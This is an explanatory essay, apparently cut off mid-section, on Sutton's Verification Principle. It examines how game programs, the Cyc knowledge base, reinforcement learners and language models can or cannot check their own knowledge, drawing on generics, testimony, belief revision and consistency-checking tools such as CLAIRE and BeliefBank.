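# Can AI systems verify their own knowledge?

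## The question and the systems it is asked about

The computer scientist Richard Sutton set out the Verification Principle in a short essay, *Verification, The Key to AI*, on 15 November 2001. The principle is that an AI system can create knowledge, and keep it correct, only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Verifying a claim here means testing it against something that could show it to be false, and reaching a verdict.

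His example was "Birds have wings". In research projects of the time, people were typing sentences like this into large databases. A program could look the sentence up and combine it with "a canary is a bird" to conclude that a canary has wings, but it could not check whether birds have wings. If someone had typed "Birds have wheels", the program would have concluded that canaries have wheels.

Sutton thought that nearly all AI systems in 2001 were in this position. The question is whether that is still true 25 years later, and what a system would need to find and correct its own errors without people.

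### Why checking limits size

Sutton's case for the principle is mostly practical. Any large store of knowledge contains mistakes. If the system cannot tell whether it is working properly, people have to check and repair it, so it can grow no larger than they can monitor and understand. Sutton quoted the slogan "Never program anything bigger than your head" to describe this limit.

Sutton's evidence came from early chess programs. Many of their programmers wrote rules about which moves to make in which kinds of position. There were so many kinds of position that the rules piled up and began to interact in ways nobody had foreseen. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and a thousand form 499,500. The programs needed constant maintenance and soon lost out to programs that searched possible moves by brute force. In a note of 12 November, Sutton (2001) had already framed the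 matter as one of responsibility, since some of what a system holds will inevitably be wrong and either people or the machine must correct it.

Sutton sets no exact limit on how much knowledge people can check. A team can check more than one person can, and good software helps. But he claims that the work of checking grows with the knowledge, so people eventually fall behind. A system could therefore hold only true statements and still fall short of his standard, if people had done all the checking.

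### What the game programs could check

A system may be able to check only some of its knowledge, as Sutton showed with game programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could check its choice of move. It built a tree of its possible moves, the replies to each, and its answers to those replies. During the longer searches of that match, it examined 126 million positions a second on average, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*. In three minutes it could follow every line about twelve half-moves deep and some lines much further. A scoring function rated the position at the end of each line, and the machine then worked backwards through the tree, assuming good play by both sides, to score the move it was considering. Deep Blue could therefore judge a move without being told whether it was good, and its search could expose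 a tempting capture that lost the queen five moves later.

The scoring function got very little of this automatic checking, and people decided where to apply it. The function added up values for roughly 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no enemy pawn, and people had created or tuned the large majority of these by hand. Campbell and colleagues describe two exceptions. One tool looked for patterns whose values did not settle, which the team then examined by hand. Another analysed the values for the pawns that shelter the king and showed that people had set them too low, so the team raised them before the 1997 match. Errors in the function could also affect the moves, because a deeper search would only steer the machine more reliably towards any kind of position that the function overrated.

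TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, also improved its scoring function. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, built it around a neural network, which is in effect a long formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine its output. The network took in a board position and put out an estimate of how the game would end. It began with random weights and played both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimate. After each move, the training program changed the weights by this rule:

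Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and α is a small number that limits the size of each change. The sum runs over all positions so far in the game. For each position k, ∇Yₖ gives the direction to move the weights to raise that position's estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. If the estimate rises from one step to the next, the earlier estimates were probably too low, and the rule raises them. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

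That last step carries the weight. During a game the rule only compares one estimate with another, and both may be wrong. The result of the game comes from the rules of backgammon and can contradict the network. (Sutton had developed this family of methods, temporal-difference learning, so his favourable example was partly a success of his own.)

Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a network given only the raw board as input, reached a strong intermediate level at backgammon after playing 200,000 games against itself. This matched his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games with the help of hand-designed features. After Tesauro added those features to TD-Gammon, it far surpassed all earlier programs, and a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had answered certain opening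 rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times with different dice and rated another move higher. Top players tried that move, won with it, and by 1995 had all but dropped slotting from tournament play.

Neither program had to learn what its moves would do. This matters little in a board game, because a programmer can specify every legal move and its effect exactly. Sutton's complaint was about using planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, in the real world, where the outcomes of actions are often uncertain. Someone who takes a bagel to a colleague's office may not find her there, and the drive to work takes longer on some days than others. Most planners of the time relied on people to enter the outcome of every action accurately by hand, even though these outcomes might make up most of the knowledge in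 the system.

### Hand-built knowledge bases

The rest of the comparison covers three kinds of system, which differ in the source and form of their knowledge. The oldest is the knowledge base, a store of explicit statements that a program can look up and reason with. Sutton mentioned the best-known one, Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. In another note, dated 14 November, Sutton (2001) called such work "database AI" and objected that it embraces having people maintain the knowledge.

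By 1995 Cyc had taken a person-century of work. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that it held about a million handcrafted statements built from some 100,000 concepts. The statements were too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat stressed that such statements hold only by default. The one about hearts is wrong during heart surgery, for example, so Cyc's staff filed each statement under one or more contexts in which it holds.

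Adding a statement was slow. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how staff read a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to see that the wet head is the horse's. They wrote down that horses have heads and barns do not, then generalized the first part from horses to animals. They put this into formal logic and checked by hand that it was usually true, general enough and in the right context. A reasoning program could derive a vast number of further conclusions from these entries, and it could print every step behind an answer and the source of every fact it used.

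By 2023, four decades and 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc had produced tens of millions of hand-written statements. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million statements and the cost at $200 million. Lenat had hoped that these statements would let the system begin learning for itself by reading, but according to Liu that breakthrough never came.

With 30 million statements, Cyc did grow beyond what one person could keep in mind, but its history still gives Sutton some support. When the company behind Cyc tried larger teams, total productivity generally fell, which Lenat and Marcus attributed to lost coherence and longer reporting chains. Lenat also reports that Cyc kept one very general reasoning program as a last resort for hard questions. Staff eventually noticed that more than a million calls in a row to this program had timed out, then found that this had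 been happening for decades, and switched it off. The fault was in Cyc's reasoning software rather than in a stored fact, but it remained until people happened to notice it.

### Agents that learn from results

The second kind of system acts and learns from the results. In reinforcement learning, as Tesauro explains it, a program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that indicates how good or bad the action was. No teacher supplies the right answer. The reward often comes only after a long series of actions, and the program must then work out which of them made it high or low.

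TD-Gammon is an agent of this kind, and its knowledge consists of predictions about how games will end. Sutton's later proposals extend the idea to general knowledge of the world. Tesauro was cautious about how well the method would work beyond games. A backgammon program can simulate its whole environment and generate unlimited practice. But a program that learns to trade shares may have only a fixed record of past prices, and a robot must also learn how its motor commands produce movement.

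### Language models

The third kind, the language model, did not exist in its present form in 2001. It is a neural network that predicts text, and it gets most of its factual knowledge from the first stage of training, called pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, such as "A canary is a kind of", the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, "bird". A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program shifts all the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

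After many repetitions the network predicts "bird" with confidence, and in that sense its weights hold the fact. Researchers measure a model's knowledge in a similar way, through its predictions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on invented biographies in which a model could predict certain tokens only if it had learned the facts about that person. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) acquired facts during its first 20,000 training steps, then continued to both learn and forget facts. The penalty depends on how well a prediction agrees with the text, so if the text says that birds have wheels, predicting "wings" increases the penalty.

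To answer a question, the model turns it into tokens and computes probabilities for the next token. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. If a model gives "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 15% after "The capital of Australia is", roughly one answer in seven will name Sydney. The sentences that follow will build on that error, because the model's earlier words are part of the text it continues.

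Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores add a signal about how well an answer did its task, which pretraining lacks because its only signal is which token came next.

No one writes down a list of the facts a language model stores. Each fact depends on many weights, which also contribute to other facts, so there is no separate entry for "Birds have wings" to read. Lenat and Marcus therefore place language models at the opposite extreme from Cyc, with essentially no explicit knowledge.

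Asking the model for a summary does not help much either. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more men or more women, and it answered men. They compared this answer with a list of more than 100 million statements that an earlier project had drawn from OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 for over $14,000. On the list, entries marked female outnumbered those marked male by 1.16 to 1. The comparison is loose, since it sets a chat answer against statements drawn out one question at a time, but it gives little reason to trust the answer.

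Researchers build such a list by starting with one name and asking the model for everything it can state about it in short subject-relation-object form. They then ask about each new name in the replies and repeat the process. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) present a tool in *GPTKB Studio* that does this for any model and topic. A run on Germany took 6.3 days and yielded 223,237 statements. They describe the result as a lower bound on what a model holds, because the wording of the questions affects the output, and they add that researchers still disagree about what should count as a model's knowledge. The language of the questions also affects the number of statements. One model produced about 63,900 statements about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

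These lists mix true statements with false ones. Giordano and colleagues found that one model placed the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a San Francisco skyscraper, near its base instead of near its top. Ghosh and colleagues had a second language model check a sample of the GPT-4.1 list against web search results, and it rated 75% of the statements true. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Wikipedia and selected websites supported 68.4% of a random sample of the claims. The evidence was inconclusive for another 30.5%, which may be obscure truths or plausible inventions.

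## What it means for a system to verify what it knows

To tell an obscure truth from a plausible invention, a system needs a claim that comes with conditions under which it would be false. The system must be able to get evidence that could contradict the claim, and it must check that evidence against the conditions to reach a verdict. It must then correct any errors it finds. Correction is not strictly part of the test, but Sutton's principle requires it because the principle is about keeping knowledge correct.

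*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) gives the everyday example of "My keys are in my pocket", which amounts to a prediction that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys. I test the prediction by reaching in, and if I feel no keys, I stop believing they are there and look somewhere else. Patting a different pocket would not test the claim, because nothing I found there could count against it.

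### Consistency, calibration and justification

Consistency is one of several qualities that are easy to confuse with verification. A set of statements is consistent if it contains no contradictions. Suppose someone replaced "wings" with "wheels" in every entry about birds in a knowledge base. The entries would still agree with one another, so a program that searched for contradictions would miss the mistake unless some other entry ruled out wheels on animals.

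Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers. But because all 100 answers have the same stated confidence, it can't be used to tell which 80 are right.

Justification means having good reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend, a highly reliable sports reporter, who tells you that your team won last night. You are justified in believing her, even though you have not checked the result yourself.

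A claim can also pass a test without deserving much trust. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, trained two predictors on data from a robotic arm that a person was operating. At each moment t, both had to estimate this sum:

G = C₍ₜ₊₁₎ + γC₍ₜ₊₂₎ + γ²C₍ₜ₊₃₎ + …

Here C is the angle of the elbow, and γ = 0.99 gives later readings less weight, so that the sum mostly reflects the next 2.5 seconds. The two predictors differed only in how they represented the arm's situation. The first produced estimates that rose and fell before the angle did, while the second produced estimates that followed the angle. When Kearney and Pilarski compared the estimates with what the arm went on to do, the second predictor had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. The error score was a real test of accuracy, since either predictor could have scored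 worse. But it did not test whether the estimates anticipated changes in the angle, which is the reason to give predictions to the controller of an artificial limb.

Any score is also measured over a particular set of situations, and Kearney and Pilarski point out that nothing in the world determines which set is the right one to use. They draw on a puzzle by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. She correctly takes it for a barn, and she identifies barns reliably at home, but she would have mistaken a fake for a real one a mile further on.

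### Grounding: the doorway and the chair

Knowledge is grounded when it is tied to what a system senses and does. A robot's doorway detector is grounded if it works from camera images and the robot steers by its output. In a note of 14 November, Sutton (2001) observed that such a robot could drive up to a "doorway", fail to get through, and learn nothing. Its program does not treat the failure as evidence about the detector, so the robot will make the same mistake again unless a person steps in. He thought robots of the time typically had plenty of grounded knowledge but almost no way to check it.

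His remedy was to pair the action with a test of whether it worked. A robot with only a chair detector depends on people to say which things are chairs. If the robot also has routines for trying to sit, and can measure whether it succeeded, it can check "that is a chair" by trying to sit on the thing. The claim is false if the robot cannot sit on it. The robot can use each result to adjust the detector.

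The test also changes the claim. A low wall passes and a doll's chair fails, so the robot learns to recognise things it can sit on, which are not quite the same as chairs. Sutton accepted this and called the result a recogniser of "sittable" things. He thought that attaching a test to a statement specifies what it really means. But the test must be chosen carefully. A robot that identified doorways only by whether it could get through them would wrongly reject a doorway with a locked door.

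A system can need far more abilities to check a statement than to use it. Sutton's example is "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor". A robot can make a plan from that statement alone, but to check it, the robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors, getting past people and coping with a closed stairway. It also needs a way to tell whether it has reached the lunchroom, which it could lack even if it had all the routines for getting there.

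### What would refute "Birds have wings"

Sutton's most famous example, "Birds have wings", is harder to check than a chair because it does not state when it would be false. It is a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Generics allow exceptions, and no fixed percentage decides whether people accept them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "books are paperbacks", though more than 80% of books are. They accept "ducks lay eggs" but not "ducks are female", even though only female ducks lay eggs.

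Moa, extinct birds of New Zealand, had no wings. *Reconstruction and in vivo analysis of the extinct tbx5 gene* (Huynen, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) reports that they are the only order of birds with no skeletal evidence of forelimbs. They kept only a finger-sized bone from the shoulder girdle, with no socket for a wing bone. Their flightless relatives, such as the ostrich and the emu, have reduced wings. Even the kiwi has wings, according to *Ratite birds* in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia.

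People who learn about moa, which were wingless, usually still say that birds have wings. To check the sentence "birds have wings", a system therefore has to replace it with a more exact claim, and the possible replacements need different tests.

A system can test the claim that all birds have wings by searching for a counterexample, since no number of winged birds could prove it. A single skeleton of a moa, a bird that had no wings, is enough to refute the claim.

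"Normal birds have wings" needs a standard of normality that does not itself mention wings. Otherwise the system could call every wingless bird abnormal, and nothing would count against the claim. One theory in the encyclopedia, from Asher, Morreau and Pelletier, holds that a generic is true if each member of the kind would have the property if things went as normally as possible for it. This accounts for a sparrow that has lost a wing to a cat. But leg bones suggest that moa were probably already wingless 16 to 19 million years ago, so having no wings was normal for a moa. Taken literally, the theory makes "Birds have wings" false unless the context leaves moa out.

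To verify the claim "97% of birds have wings", a system has to count, and it must first decide whether to count living birds, species, or every bird that has ever lived. A single wingless bird, such as a moa, neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Suppose the system examines 1,000 living birds chosen at random and finds that all of them have wings. If the true share were 97%, the chance of that result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. The sample therefore refutes "97% of living birds have wings", though it is what one would expect if all living birds have them.

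The linguist Ariel Cohen proposes that a generic can also be true because a member of the kind is more likely than not to have the property, or because it is more likely to have it than members of comparable kinds. The condition must also hold within every salient division of the kind, so "bees are sterile" is false because queens are fertile. It is unclear whether moa count as a salient division of birds. Default reasoning, a branch of logic, lets a program conclude that a canary has wings unless it has information to the contrary, but the program needs another way to check whether the default is a good one.

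No single rule would work for every generic. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) used language models to estimate which quantifier best fitted generics from ordinary text. "All" and "most" each fitted best in about 40% of cases, and "some" in about 18%. The figure for "all" may be too high, because language models tend to read generics as more sweeping than they are.

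Language models can judge generics much as people do without checking them. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, built on an earlier study in which people had rated such statements from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). For statements that give a kind some property, this formula described the ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is the rating, and P, from 0 to 100, is how likely people think a member of the kind is to have the property. C, from −3 to +3, is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than a similar one. If P is 5, the formula gives a rating of about 0.6 for a distinctive property (C = 2) and −2.7 for an undistinctive one (C = −1). This helps explain how people can accept "mosquitoes carry malaria".

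The twelve language models that Abassy and colleagues tested combined the two factors similarly, though less clearly. The model's own rating of whether the statement was factually accurate mattered most, and that rating involved no new evidence about mosquitoes or birds. A model that accepts "Birds have wings" on this basis agrees with people but has not verified the statement.

Generics can also introduce errors when people pass them on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people often accepted a generic about an unfamiliar animal after learning that 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals had the property. Other people, who heard only the generic, estimated very high percentages, often 100%. A system that learns from text could pick up the same exaggeration from sentences that few readers would call false.

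### How much people may do

Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a system to maintain its own knowledge "as much as possible". This allows people some role, and they can take part in a test in at least four ways.

People may judge each case, for example by telling the robot after every guess whether the object was a chair. Sutton's demand clearly excludes this, because every new case makes more work for people. In self-verification, the system itself runs the test and reaches the verdict.

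People may also have written the evidence the robot uses. The robot might look up the object in a furniture catalogue, compare the description with what it sees, and reach its own verdict. This counts as self-verification, and the wording of Sutton's principle allows it. But his argument about size still applies, because the robot can check only what people have written down, and someone has to keep the catalogue correct.

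In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models have no "ground truth", since nothing in their set-up defines the right thing to say. He did not mind people supplying knowledge, provided that the system could then check it against such a definition. He considered mathematics different because a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

People may have built the checker, such as the routine that measures whether the robot managed to sit. Sutton allows this, since his remedy was to attach suitable tests to the robot's actions. An engineer writes the routine once, and the robot can then use it on any number of chairs. A fault in the routine could affect all those results, which raises the problem, discussed in a later section, of who checks the checker.

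Finally, people may have chosen the goal, for example by deciding that the robot should look for places to sit. Sutton allows this as well. In his framework an agent tries to increase its reward, which he describes as a number "externally received". Likewise, people decided what counts as winning for TD-Gammon, the backgammon program, but nobody had to tell it which of its moves were good.

The difference matters for the reinforcement learning that follows a language model's pretraining. People can score each answer themselves, or they can build a program that scores answers by running tests and can continue without them.

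### The Verification Principle, premise by premise

Sutton's argument about size rests on three premises: errors persist until something corrects them, people must correct those that the system cannot, and people can look after only so much. The first is hard to dispute, since Cyc's useless reasoning program ran for decades before anyone noticed. The second is weaker, because another program might do the checking. The word "itself" in Sutton's principle seems to exclude that, but his reasons do not, since they concern only the limits of people.

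Those limits also depend on the kind of knowledge. Thousands of people could divide up the work of checking a list of mountain heights, because an error about one mountain hardly affects the others. Rules that interact are much harder to divide up, as the early chess programmers found.

The principle is also broader than the argument supports. The argument is about size and reliability, whereas the Sutton essay says that a system can *create* knowledge only to the extent that it can verify it. A small database that people maintain perfectly is consistent with the argument but not with the principle, unless its contents don't count as the system's own knowledge.

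The lunchroom example raises another problem for Sutton. If a test is much harder to write than the statement it checks, and people have to write one for every statement, then requiring a system to check itself gives them more work. The requirement is practical only if one test can check many statements, as the sitting test does for chairs.

In a March 2000 note, Sutton had suggested a general way to do this, which is to express each piece of knowledge as a prediction with a starting situation, a way of behaving, and an event that ends the trial. For example, "A bus will come within the hour" becomes "If you go to the corner at noon and wait, the bus will have come by one o'clock." A single procedure can test any statement in this form: start in the situation, behave as described until the event occurs, and compare the result with the prediction. No one has to interpret the statement or decide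 whether it was true. The section on experience discusses how much knowledge can be put in this form.

### Knowledge that people take on trust

The strongest objection to Sutton is that people do not meet his standard either. Hardly anyone who knows that moa were wingless has examined a skeleton. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) reports that most philosophers regard what others tell us as an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to gain knowledge as broad as we usually think we have. If people can know things without checking them, it is not obvious why a machine could not.

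One answer goes back to David Hume, who thought we trust testimony because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. His modern followers, called reductionists, say that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. A machine could meet this requirement by testing how reliable its sources are instead of testing every statement.

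Suppose an AI system has a million statements from one source, checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the statements were false, a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The system could reasonably conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%. But that would still allow for thousands of false statements, and the sample would not identify them.

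C. A. J. Coady (1992) doubted that people could collect enough evidence of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of his objections. First, to confirm what Alice says, I may have to rely on Bill, and to trust Bill I may have to rely on Carly, so the checking becomes circular or never ends. Second, almost nobody has personally confirmed enough facts about history, medicine or biology to show that testimony on these subjects is generally reliable.

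Some reductionists reply that a hearer only needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If a friend has often told you about new pets, and each time you visited and saw them, you have good reason to believe him about his new puppy. This works because you could see the animals for yourself. A system that can only read has to check one person's testimony against another's.

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that trust comes before any such evidence. In a 1764 passage quoted in *T. Reid's argument*, he reasoned that if trust in others came from experience, it should grow with experience. But he held that children trust without limit and learn to withhold trust as they grow up. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* develops this point. Coady and others defend a modern version of Reid's view, in which a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt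 it.

On this view, a machine could start by believing what people have written. It would still need to notice reasons for doubt, and some defenders of the view say that a hearer must actively look for them. Critics think the view is still too lenient, because it would entitle someone to believe an anonymous blogger merely because they had no reason not to. Reid's argument also relied on human nature: people tend to believe others, but they also tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust. Pretraining gives a language model only something like the tendency to believe, because it favours agreement with the text whether or not the text is true.

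Patel put a related objection to Sutton, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. No one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making bait to finding the seal and preparing the meat so it is safe to eat, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to learning by trial and error and by prediction.

"Small" seems the wrong word for what people know about moa, or about most of history. But the seal hunters give Sutton some support. If a method they have copied stops working, they will find out when they go hungry. They test the method only as a whole, though. A pointless step could survive for generations, because the hunters would still catch seals.

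People can learn from testimony, which is a good reason to doubt that a system must verify knowledge to acquire it. Testimony is much weaker evidence that knowledge can stay correct when no one checks it. People can rely on books that say moa had no wings because researchers have examined the bones and can revise the books if a wing bone turns up. A system meant to work without people would need another way to get such evidence and act on it.

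## Checking facts against one another

The easiest evidence for a system to get is the information it already has. If two of its statements contradict each other, at least one is false, and a program can detect this without new observations, experiments or human help.

### Recording the reasons

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program he called a truth maintenance system. It works alongside a reasoning program and records the justifications for each statement. A statement is "in", meaning the system currently treats it as true, only while at least one of its justifications holds. Otherwise it is "out", but the system keeps it on file in case it is needed again.

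A justification can also depend on something being absent. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986) gives the general form as "Unless there is evidence to the contrary infer A". This default reasoning lets a program conclude that a canary has wings. New facts can remove a default conclusion, though they never remove a conclusion in ordinary logic.

Suppose the store contains "a moa is a bird" and the rule that a bird has wings unless it is an exception. The reasoning program concludes that a moa has wings. The truth maintenance system records that this conclusion depends on the rule and "a moa is a bird" being in, and on "a moa is an exception" being out. The program then concludes that a moa can flap its wings, and the system records "a moa has wings" as the reason.

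Now someone adds "a moa has no wings". The reasoning program reports a contradiction, and the truth maintenance system traces the justifications backwards from it. "A moa has no wings" and "a moa is a bird" are entries that don't depend on other statements. But "a moa has wings" depends on the absence of "a moa is an exception", so it is an assumption. The system retracts it by adding "a moa is an exception", with the contradiction as the justification. It also retracts the conclusion about flapping, which had no other support. The rule still applies to canaries. If someone later withdraws "a moa has no wings", the exception loses its justification and the system restores "a moa has wings".

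The system reaches the right outcome here only because whoever wrote the rule allowed for exceptions. If they had entered "all birds have wings" as a plain fact, the system would have found no assumption to retract and could only have reported the conflict. The procedure also treats a false entry the same way as a true one. If someone enters "a canary has no wings", the system makes canaries an exception, and the store is consistent again but wrong about canaries.

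### What logic leaves open

Without the "unless", the example has three plain statements: all birds have wings, a moa is a bird, and a moa has no wings. Any two of them could be true together, but all three could not, so dropping any one makes the rest consistent. Dropping "all birds have wings" leaves a wingless bird, which is what the bones show. Dropping "a moa is a bird" leaves a wingless animal of some other kind, and dropping "a moa has no wings" leaves a bird with wings.

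When beliefs conflict, logic alone does not determine which one to give up. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a black swan caught in Sweden, which contradicts a database entry that all European swans are white. Even if the system drops the general rule, it has to decide how much of it to keep. For example, if the rule that all birds have wings fails for moa, the system could still hold that all birds except moa have wings, or only that all birds except some from New Zealand do.

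In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to make such changes, now called the AGM model after their initials. It includes a set of postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable revision should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic ones, and two of them matter most for the moa. Success requires the system to accept the new statement. Consistency requires the result to be free of contradiction, unless the new statement contradicts itself. The model builds a revision from two steps:

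K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is the set of current beliefs and p is the new statement. The system first removes enough beliefs from K that K no longer implies the opposite of p (written ¬p), and then adds p. Here p is "a moa has no wings", so K must no longer imply that a moa has wings. The system can give up "all birds have wings" or "a moa is a bird", and the postulates permit either. In this model, the system has some way of choosing, but the postulates do not specify it.

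Success also makes the outcome depend on the order in which statements arrive. If the system knows that moa were wingless birds and someone then adds "all birds have wings", it must accept the false generalization and give up something true about moa. According to the encyclopedia, Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, because it can be reasonable to reject a statement as too implausible.

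Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the least useful first. This generally favours laws of nature over single facts, because laws explain more. A system that treated "all birds have wings" as a law would therefore tend to conclude that moa were not birds. Researchers concluded that moa were wingless birds because they could examine skeletons.

It also matters whether a system records where its beliefs came from. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under the AGM model, the person again believes that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only source for that was the novel. A system that records justifications, as Doyle's did, can avoid this mistake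 because it no longer counts the novel as support for any belief.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Doyle's system relied on another program to report contradictions. Finding them is most of the work in a large body of ordinary prose. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that looks for contradictions across English Wikipedia. The paper's estimates imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion separate facts, which would make nearly three billion billion pairs, so CLAIRE has to search for likely conflicts instead of comparing every pair.

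A language model first splits a passage into short statements that each make sense alone. CLAIRE takes up to ten steps to check each statement. At each step, the model can search the rest of Wikipedia, get an explanation of a technical term, or distinguish between people or things with similar names. Each search returns 15 passages, which the model uses to choose the next step. Finally, it gives the statement a score from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (a definite conflict).

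One conflict was about the architect Lúcio Costa. The article on his colleague Oscar Niemeyer gave Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the article on Costa gave a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. Other conflicts involved more than two statements, so comparing statements in pairs could miss them. For example, one article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC, a second traced the sentence to a particular tomb, and a third dated the seal from that tomb to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

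To estimate how common contradictions are in Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn from it at random. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else there. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The true share is probably higher, because CLAIRE can miss conflicts.

They also tested it on a harder set of facts, chosen so that about a third were in conflict. Given a random conflicting fact and a random consistent one from the test portion, CLAIRE gave the conflicting fact the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its yes-or-no judgments were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent. These results used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

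Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from misunderstanding context. It mixed up people with the same name, compared figures from different years, and treated rounded numbers as contradictions. It could also flag "Alice believes Earth is flat" as conflicting with "Bob believes Earth is round", although both statements can be true. One Wikipedia editor complained that it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive.

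Despite the false alarms, CLAIRE helped people find contradictions. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE.

People still had to decide whether each conflict was real and which statement was wrong. The two articles about Costa don't show whether his age or his birth date is wrong, and Semnani and colleagues expect editors to check the original sources. The hired reviewers who labelled the harder set spent an average of 6.5 minutes per fact just deciding whether there was a conflict. If CLAIRE flagged facts across all of Wikipedia at the rate it did in the random sample, reviewing them at that speed would take about 8,000 person-years. That is four times the labour that went into Cyc, and the kind of burden Sutton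 had in mind.

### Making a language model agree with itself

Language models can contradict themselves when asked related questions. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports an exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless and then that it is blue. The model also answered that plants produce oxygen and that the gas they produce is green.

BeliefBank was an early attempt to make a model's answers consistent without retraining the model. It stored the model's yes-or-no answers along with its confidence in each. People supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a bird, X has wings" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Each rule had a penalty for breaking it. Changing one of the model's answers also carried a penalty, which grew with the model's confidence in that answer. A program called a constraint solver then looked for the set of answers with the smallest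 total penalty.

Suppose the model answers that a moa is a bird (confidence 0.9) and that it has no wings (0.6), and the rule that birds have wings has a weight of 0.8. These three statements can't all be true, so the solver drops the one with the lowest number and wrongly concludes that the moa has wings. If the model had been 95% confident that moas have no wings, the solver would have broken the rule instead and kept the correct answer. Whether the solver drops the right statement therefore depends on how accurate the confidences and weights are.

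Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed rose from 72.5% to 96%. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of true statements the model accepted with the share of accepted statements that were true. The original model tended to accept almost any statement, including "a poodle is a bathroom", so the solver caught many of its mistakes using rules about what an animal or plant cannot be. For example, the model had accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with a pine being a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

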